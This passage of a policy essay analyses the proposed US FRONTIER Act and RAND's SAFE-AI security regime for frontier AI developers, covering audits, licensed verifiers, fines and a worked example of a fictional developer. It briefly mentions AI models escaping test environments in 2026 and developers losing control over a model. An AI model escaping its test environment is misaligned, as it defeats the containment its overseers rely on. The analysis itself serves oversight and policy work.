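Like the state laws, the bill would make large developers publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. A developer would count as large if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and earned more than $50 million in the same period. The state laws count a developer as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so the bill would cover some start-ups that earn too little to need a framework under those laws.

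Several provisions of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, would close gaps in the state laws. A developer's framework would have to cover the security of "nonpublic" weights, which would clearly include the secret weights of a model already on sale. The state laws use the word "unreleased", which may not cover those weights. Developers would also have to send the government unredacted copies of the documents they publish.

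The developer would have 72 hours to report any unauthorised access to its weights or theft of them, even if nobody had been hurt. If the researcher from the first section sold a copy, the 72 hours would start when her employer had good reason to believe the theft had happened. Developers would also have to report loss of control over a model, so they would probably have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face.

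The bill's most important change for security plans is that it would let the government set minimum requirements for frameworks. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would have 180 days to write them and would have to review them every year. The official could, for instance, require developers to defend their weights against RAND's level 3 attackers, or ask only for a general description of their defenses. Because the bill allows either, its effect on weight theft would depend heavily on who held the job.

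### Licensed verifiers and emergency orders

All large developers would need a yearly audit like the one in Illinois. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the government. The verifier would judge whether the company's protections were adequate and whether the company had kept its promises. It would report at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time, which would make an unwelcome finding harder to hide.

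A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out. This gives the verifier a reason to be strict, although the developer still pays the verifier.

The standard that verifiers would apply is less convincing. Under the bill, protection is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the size and likelihood of both. A model with large enough benefits could therefore pass even if its developer had left out security measures well worth their cost. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and carry a 10 per cent chance of a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model would pass even if another $100 million of security could halve the risk.

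The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The secretary would normally first have to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and the developer could challenge it at a hearing and in court.

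In June, Anthropic had none of these assurances. The bypass would probably not have met the bill's test either, since the bill's threshold for catastrophic risk is almost as high as the state laws'. Under the bill, emergency orders would be the only way the federal government could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But Lutnick's letter cited foreign military intelligence, so a future secretary might argue that export controls were still available on that ground.

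| Question | June letter | Executive Order 14409 | September accord | FRONTIER Act, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the threat model? | Commerce named foreign military intelligence as the danger | The NSA tests cyber abilities; nobody has to write one for theft | The company, if it chooses to | The developer, under federal minimum requirements |
| Who approves the plan? | Nobody; Commerce judged the safeguards itself | Nobody | The company | Nobody in advance; a verifier judges the largest developers' plans |
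| What triggers an update? | Commerce's concerns | Nothing in the order | The board committee may act on audit reports | A yearly review, or a verifier's findings |
| Who checks? | Commerce's testers | Agencies, if the developer offers access | An outside auditor | A yearly auditor and, for the largest, a licensed verifier |
| What follows failure? | Loss of the right to offer the model to foreign nationals | No penalty | Embarrassment | Fines of up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |

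At $1 million a day, a year-long breach could cost a developer $365 million. This is far more than a single $1 million fine under the California law, but less than the $600 million the EU could impose on a company with $20 billion in turnover.

### One national standard

The bill would bar states from imposing their own requirements on AI developers for outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. The bill might also affect a September 2026 California law on certifying independent AI evaluators. A June discussion draft would have overridden state rules on model development for only three years. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares that draft with the state laws.

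Rep. Obernolte's office says the bill would give the largest developers "a single, clear national standard". Companies would then not have to report the same incident to several governments under different definitions. The bill is stricter than the state laws on most points about model weights, so the public would lose little if the new under secretary wrote strong rules. State attorneys general could still receive the reports and sue for fines. Generally applicable laws would also remain in force, probably including public nuisance law.

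Developers would have a year after the bill became law to publish their federal frameworks, and the first verifiers could start even later. If the override took effect immediately, developers might spend months under neither state nor federal rules. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal one began.

### The argument over mandatory rules

The administration argues that mandatory licensing would slow American companies without making the country safer. The executive order credits the industry's lead partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", though he expected the government to develop more rules on frontier releases. After the September meeting, Trump said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing".

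This argument has some merit, because the chemical programme's backlog suggests that a similar regime for AI could leave finished models waiting for months. But the June letter also imposed a licence requirement, and Anthropic had no published criteria to meet. A developer could plan more easily for a slow licensing system with known rules than for a fast one without them.

Anthropic made a similar argument on the day it shut down the models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set by law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, objected that officials were making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Some Republicans were uneasy too. Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine the export agency's policies instead of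 paying for more enforcement. The agency wanted to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

Lau and colleagues report that in September Amodei called for slower AI development and promised that outside evaluators would work inside Anthropic. Amodei's follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that, like the FRONTIER Act, would require risk assessments and outside scrutiny. Amodei also wants the law to put evaluators inside every frontier developer. These evaluators could notice a bypassed control the same day, while a verifier that visited every six months might find the bypass only in old logs.

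Congress has been slow to act. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, but the bill has not become law and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts in September to fast-track two other AI safety bills. Semafor describes a separate effort by Republican senators Ted Cruz and John Thune and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar to write a bill on catastrophic risks. Cruz said it would address biological and nuclear threats, so it could do more about the misuse of models than the theft of their weights unless the senators add a duty to protect the weights.

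## RAND's proposed security regime for AI developers

In a 2025 study for RAND, Mitch and colleagues designed SAFE-AI (Securing Advanced Frontier Environment—AI), a regime that would require a regulator to approve a frontier AI developer's security plan in advance. No US law requires this, and the FRONTIER Act wouldn't either. The researchers offer SAFE-AI as an illustration, alongside three milder options.

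### The regimes RAND compared

The design draws on US security rules for nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health records, payment cards, cloud services and government contractors. Mitch and colleagues refer to seven regimes, although one of their tables lists eight and another leaves out cloud services. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cyber security between January and March 2025. Some officials were reluctant to talk because a new administration was taking over, and few interviewees worked for AI developers.

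The team also found too little public data on the regulated companies' security to say which approach gives the best security. Its evidence therefore mostly concerns whether companies follow the rules, which matters but doesn't guarantee that they keep their data safe.

### Weak enforcement in other industries

In 1965 a power failure cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. The electricity industry responded by setting up a body, now called NERC, to write voluntary reliability rules, which some companies didn't fully follow. NERC eventually asked for legal powers, and in 2005, two years after an even larger blackout, Congress let it penalise companies. In 2019 federal auditors found that the industry's compulsory cyber standards still did not fully cover the practices that a leading standards body recommended.

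The health regulator had legal powers but too few people to use them. More than a million organisations must protect patients' records under HIPAA, a federal law. Between 2010 and 2023 the number of investigators fell by 30 per cent, while breaches and complaints rose substantially. At one point there were only 60 investigators, or one for more than 16,000 organisations. In the early years the regulator relied mainly on organisations' self-assessments. When it began to audit a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards.

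The Defense Department had a similar experience when it initially let contractors certify their own security. In 2019, auditors checked a sample of contractors and found that some lacked multifactor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Many contractors now need an outside assessment to win work.

Slow approval can lead people to bypass a regime. Cloud companies need authorisation under a programme called FedRAMP to serve federal agencies, but the programme couldn't keep up with applications, and some agencies used unapproved services.

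Bad tools can also make an inspection worthless. The payment card industry requires automated scans for known weaknesses. Researchers who tested the scanners found that some did not reliably detect these weaknesses, so companies with serious unresolved flaws sometimes received certificates.

Staffing should be easier for AI, because sixty investigators would be a large team for ten developers. The faulty scanners are a more worrying precedent, because an AI regulator with enough staff but poor tests could certify a developer whose weights are easy to steal.

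### How SAFE-AI would work

Under SAFE-AI, Congress would turn the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, into a regulator called the AI Safety and Security Institute. A five-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee its major decisions.

A developer would first register its model through a secure portal. It would estimate how many computing operations the training took, describe the type of model and say where the computing power came from. The institute would then place the developer in a tier. Mitch and colleagues give illustrative thresholds for the tiers.

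| Tier | Operations used in training | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1, high risk | More than 10²⁶ | Plan to meet the baseline rules and defend against states; regular audits, government penetration tests and continuous reporting |
| 2, medium risk | 10²³ to 10²⁶ | Plan to meet the baseline rules; yearly audits |
| 3, low risk | Less than 10²³ | Register, meet the baseline rules and certify its own compliance |

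The top threshold matches the one in the state laws. A model at the EU's original threshold of 10²⁵ would fall in the middle tier.

Developers in the top two tiers would next look for weaknesses in their systems, infrastructure, staff practices and suppliers. This assessment would largely serve as a threat model, and each developer would base its security plan on it. The institute would review the plan, approve it if it was adequate, and inspect the developer.

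The baseline rules would be prescriptive. Tier 1 developers would also have to meet performance standards, such as preventing sophisticated state attackers from copying or altering model weights.

After approving a plan, the institute would check in several ways whether the developer was following it. The developer would report serious incidents within 72 hours of discovering them, submit regular scans of its network, and send a quarterly report on smaller incidents and on how quickly it detected and handled them. Inspectors would tour sites, question engineers and executives, and compare the plan with what staff did. Government hackers from the NSA or CISA would attack the most important systems. Employees could report violations to the institute confidentially, and the law would protect them from retaliation.

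If the institute found a failure, it would usually start with a corrective action plan. The developer might get 90 days to fix a moderate problem and 30 days for a critical one, with monthly progress meetings. A developer that missed its deadline could face a fine.

| Violation | Examples | Possible fine |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Gaps in documents, late incident reports | $100,000 to $500,000 each |
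| Significant | Repeated failure to put core controls in place | $500,000 to $10 million |
| Critical | Systemic failures, wilful negligence, compromised sensitive systems | From $10 million, plus a daily amount such as $5 million until the developer fixes the problem |

The institute could also publish the names of companies that did not comply. For repeated or severe violations, it could stop a developer from training or releasing frontier models.

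Mitch and colleagues suggest capping a company's total fines at a fixed share of its yearly revenue, such as 2 per cent. A developer with $20 billion in revenue would reach its $400 million cap after 78 days of a critical violation. The EU's maximum fine is higher.

The first step is the weak point because, as under the chemical rules, a developer that corrected a problem on time would pay no fine, however long it had neglected the problem. Leniency makes sense for a missing document, but a developer that loses its weights can't correct the loss in 30 days. The institute should be able to fine a developer immediately for a critical failure.

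### One developer's year under SAFE-AI

Suppose a developer called Tamarack earns $600 million a year. In January it registers a model with 500 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), trained on 20 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the total is about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, and the institute places Tamarack in Tier 2.

In February Tamarack submits its plan. Its assessment lists an employee who takes a bribe, a break-in at its cloud supplier, and an attack through the outside company that tests its models. The institute's reviewers notice that only employees have to log in with a physical security key. Tamarack promises to give the testers keys by 1 June. The institute inspects Tamarack and approves the plan in March.

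Tamarack then decides to train a model twice as large on twice as much data. This takes four times the computing, or 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations, and moves the company into Tier 1. The run starts on 1 June and lasts 80 days, so it passes the threshold on 4 July, more than six weeks before it ends. SAFE-AI doesn't specify whether a developer must register before or after a run. If Tamarack waited until the end, the unfinished weights would have only Tier 2 protection for those weeks. So it registers the run in April, and the institute approves a stronger plan in late May, early enough to avoid delaying the run.

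NSA hackers attack Tamarack's network in July and fail to reach the weights. They don't test the outside company, because its systems belong to somebody else.

At 9am on 7 September, Tamarack discovers that an intruder has been using the new model for nine days with a tester's stolen password. The testers never received their security keys. Tamarack closes the account, and its logs show that the weights stayed on its servers. Staff then argue about whether the theft of a password from another company counts as their incident. They report the intrusion on the morning of 12 September, two days late.

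Inspectors arrive the following week. On 1 October the institute gives Tamarack until 31 October to issue the keys, and until 30 December to write a clear procedure for reporting incidents. Tamarack finishes the procedure in time, so it pays nothing for the late report. But it issues the last key on 14 November, two weeks late.

The institute treats this as a repeated failure to put a core control in place and fines Tamarack $3 million. If it had called the failure critical, the 2 per cent cap would have cut the fine from $80 million to $12 million. Tamarack would have reached that cap on the first day, so the daily fines would have given it no reason to hurry.

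For a developer of this size, the power to suspend a release matters more than the table of fines. If the new model could earn $2 million a day, holding it back for two weeks would cost the company $28 million.

### Three milder options

| | SAFE-AI | Authorisation for federal use | Industry certification | Voluntary cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Every developer the law covers | Developers that want federal agencies to use their models | Developers that join | Developers that choose to |
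| Who sets the rules | The institute | Federal procurement officials | An industry committee | Each company, with help from federal standards |
| Who checks | Government inspectors and hackers | An accredited assessor chosen by the developer | An accredited auditor | Nobody, though federal teams could test by invitation |
| Heaviest sanction | Suspension of training or release | Loss of federal business | Loss of the certificate, and publicity | None |
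| Security, as rated by RAND | High | Medium | Medium to low | Low |
| Burden on industry, as rated by RAND | High | Medium | Low | Low |

The federal scheme could start soonest, because the White House could create it through procurement rules without waiting for Congress. Its levels follow RAND's scale. A model that handles personal or financial data would need up to level 3, one that handles law enforcement or infrastructure data would need level 4, and one that handles Secret or Top Secret data would need level 5. If level 5 is not yet achievable, agencies would have to wait for the technology or grant exceptions.

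The scheme would close a gap. Federal agencies already use models through approved cloud services, but Mitch and colleagues point out that developers can offer models this way without applying the full set of controls to the systems where they build them. Someone who altered a model during training could mislead an intelligence analyst who used it, even if the cloud service was secure. But a developer that did not want government business could ignore the scheme, however dangerous its models were.

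Industry certification would use the companies' own expertise, and developers might take rules more seriously if they had helped write them. But an industry group would have difficulty making a member accept a costly finding. NERC lacked that power until Congress provided it, and a group of AI developers would lack it too. The group would have to publish a member's failures even though the member could leave.

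Voluntary cooperation is the weakest option, but it would give developers help they can't easily buy. An industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that the government shares too much technical detail that companies can get themselves, and too little analysis that helps executives make decisions. An assessment of which states are targeting AI developers, and how, would improve any developer's threat model.

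Government hackers could also spend longer imitating those states than most commercial testers do. Commercial tests typically last two to three months, while CISA once spent eight months assessing a single federal agency. But CISA's team of testers shrank in early 2025. SAFE-AI would need some of the same people for its penetration tests, so this shortage would affect the strictest option as well as the mildest.

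### Auditors who can see enough

An institute with few specialists might rely partly on private auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance, which describe how much confidence an audit deserves. They range from the lowest, where auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, to the highest, where they can rule out significant deception.

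The lowest level already matches the best current practice. For the leading developers, the paper recommends the second level in the near term, which involves more access to private information and a review of the whole organisation. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels. If Congress required an audit today, even a good auditor could not guarantee that a developer had hidden nothing important.

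Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see training processes, decision records and the inner workings of models, and to interview staff. A few members of the audit team could visit the company's premises to read the most sensitive material. Auditors would list the assumptions behind each conclusion, which would lapse if any of them stopped being true. For example, an auditor might conclude that no single employee can remove the weights, assuming that no AI agent has access to them. That conclusion would lapse as soon as the developer gave an agent access, even if the next yearly audit were ten months away.

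The paper also proposes an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation under government-approved standards. This would help with the problem the card industry had, because an auditor paid by its customers could lose its accreditation for being lenient.

### Standards for the highest levels

SAFE-AI would ask Tier 1 developers for protection at roughly RAND's levels 3 and 4. Inspectors would need to know in detail what those levels require. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 measures from RAND's levels 2 to 4 with five sets of government and industry guidance and found that, as of 2025, several important measures had no explicit standard, including how to monitor programs that use the weights and how to stage attempts to steal the weights. One inspector could therefore stage a theft that is easy to stop, another could stage one that is nearly impossible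 to stop, and both could report that they had tested the developer.

The SL5 Task Force has since drafted controls for the top level, and NIST has drafted an analysis of threats to AI data centres, but much work remains. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts what the field should do next. The ten most cost-effective tasks included writing security standards and specifying how the most demanding simulated attacks should work. The ten most important included protocols for auditing AI companies.

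Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such tests and audits and built the environments that Anthropic's models got out of in 2026. The authors disclose that the company could profit from their advice, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias. The experts' ranking is easier to trust because it agrees with the gaps RAND found separately.

Some of the technology also needs further development. Confidential computing protects data while a chip processes it, so someone who controls the server still can't read the weights. Mitch and colleagues reported that developers had begun to use it, but that nobody had run it at the scale of the largest training runs. They also called for prototypes of tamper-resistant hardware that could hold a frontier model. Developers couldn't comply with a rule requiring these technologies until engineers had built and tested them.

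NIST normally takes time to consult widely before it publishes a standard. It has started a pilot project to produce early drafts faster, at some risk of endorsing a method before experts know whether it works. Congress may add to NIST's workload. Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* on an October proposal to have NIST write guidance against distillation.

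### From one incident to a rule for everyone

A corrective plan under SAFE-AI binds only the developer that had the problem. If Tamarack's testers lacked security keys, testers at other companies may lack them too.

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a model. This is a safety case arguing that the model poses no unacceptable threat to national security. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, even if nobody was hurt, and the developer would have 24 hours to report it. A government agency could then investigate the cause and order every relevant developer to make the same improvement.

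This test is better than the one in the state laws, which depends mostly on death or injury. If a developer claims that its model can't help a novice write malware, and then finds a novice using the model to do so, the claim is false and the developer must report it, even if nobody has used the malware yet.

A developer could avoid reports by claiming very little. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests that the agency check that each case makes a few broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The proposal also covers only released models, although developers could write such cases before release. The worst incidents of 2026 involved tests, including tests of unreleased models, so an AI regime should apply the rule from the start of training.

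The nuclear industry offers a precedent for changing rules after an accident. After Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC placed at least two of its own staff at every plant. But the NRC took five years to turn the lessons of a 1975 fire into new fire rules, and AI developers would train several generations of models in that time. After the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its records voluntarily. With the power Ortega describes, an agency could have ordered every developer to check its test environments within days of the break-in.

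### Objections to the design

Small companies would find SAFE-AI expensive. Mitch and colleagues report that similar rules deter some small businesses from defence work, especially start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, and that small health providers struggled to write their own risk assessments. They propose demanding less in the lower tiers and helping companies comply.

That answer is incomplete, because the baseline rules apply in every tier and the proposal suggests that they could match RAND's level 3. OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below that level in December 2026, according to the *Financial Times*. A start-up whose model took less than a thousandth of the computing power would then need security as good as theirs. A level 2 baseline would be more reasonable for the bottom tier. The regime would also need to exempt developers that publish their weights, since anyone can already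 download them.

A more general complaint is that security plans encourage companies to fill in forms instead of stopping attackers. One expert the RAND team interviewed described treating compliance as a "check-the-box" exercise. The defence contractors that wrongly certified their own security support this complaint, but outsiders found the problem once they looked. Staff who know that government hackers will try to copy the weights in July have a good reason to make the plan work, so if a government needs to save money on SAFE-AI, it should cut the penetration tests last.

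The institute would hold every leading developer's list of weaknesses, security plan and results from government attacks, so a break-in there could be worth more to a spy than one at any single company. Inspectors could reduce this danger by reading the most sensitive material at the developer's offices and keeping only their conclusions. SAFE-AI would also publish a yearly summary of common gaps without naming companies, but with only four or five developers in Tier 1, readers might guess which ones it described. The institute should wait until a developer has fixed a weakness before describing it.

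SAFE-AI's tiers would also become outdated quickly. If algorithms kept improving as fast as they did between 2012 and 2023, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need an eighth as many in two years and would fall into Tier 2, despite being just as dangerous. The board could lower the threshold, but it would have to do so repeatedly. It would do better to use computing power to choose which models to test, and then assign tiers based on the results.

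The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wants any new law to address demonstrated risks. *EFF to Lawmakers* (Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly, 2026) argues that well-known precautions, such as better isolation and monitoring of tests, could have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face or reduced its effects. It says Congress should close gaps in existing law that let AI companies take unreasonable risks with the public's security. *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026) also points to long-standing best practices.

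EFF is largely right about the incidents of 2026, in which several systems were compromised by basic methods. But some of the best-funded companies in the industry failed to take precautions that were already well known, and publishing the advice again won't change that. NTIA, an agency of the Commerce Department, advised against relying entirely on voluntary best practices and recommended making some measures compulsory, depending on the risk. In September, ARI (2026) and other groups asked the Senate to go further, with binding government standards and mandatory independent audits.

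Waiting for a demonstrated risk is also a poor way to prevent theft, because the first confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights could itself do serious harm. Ordinary good practice would not stop a leading state's intelligence service. Congress could still start where EFF and RAND agree, by requiring the well-known precautions now. The institute would need several years to develop the standards for levels 4 and 5 in any case.
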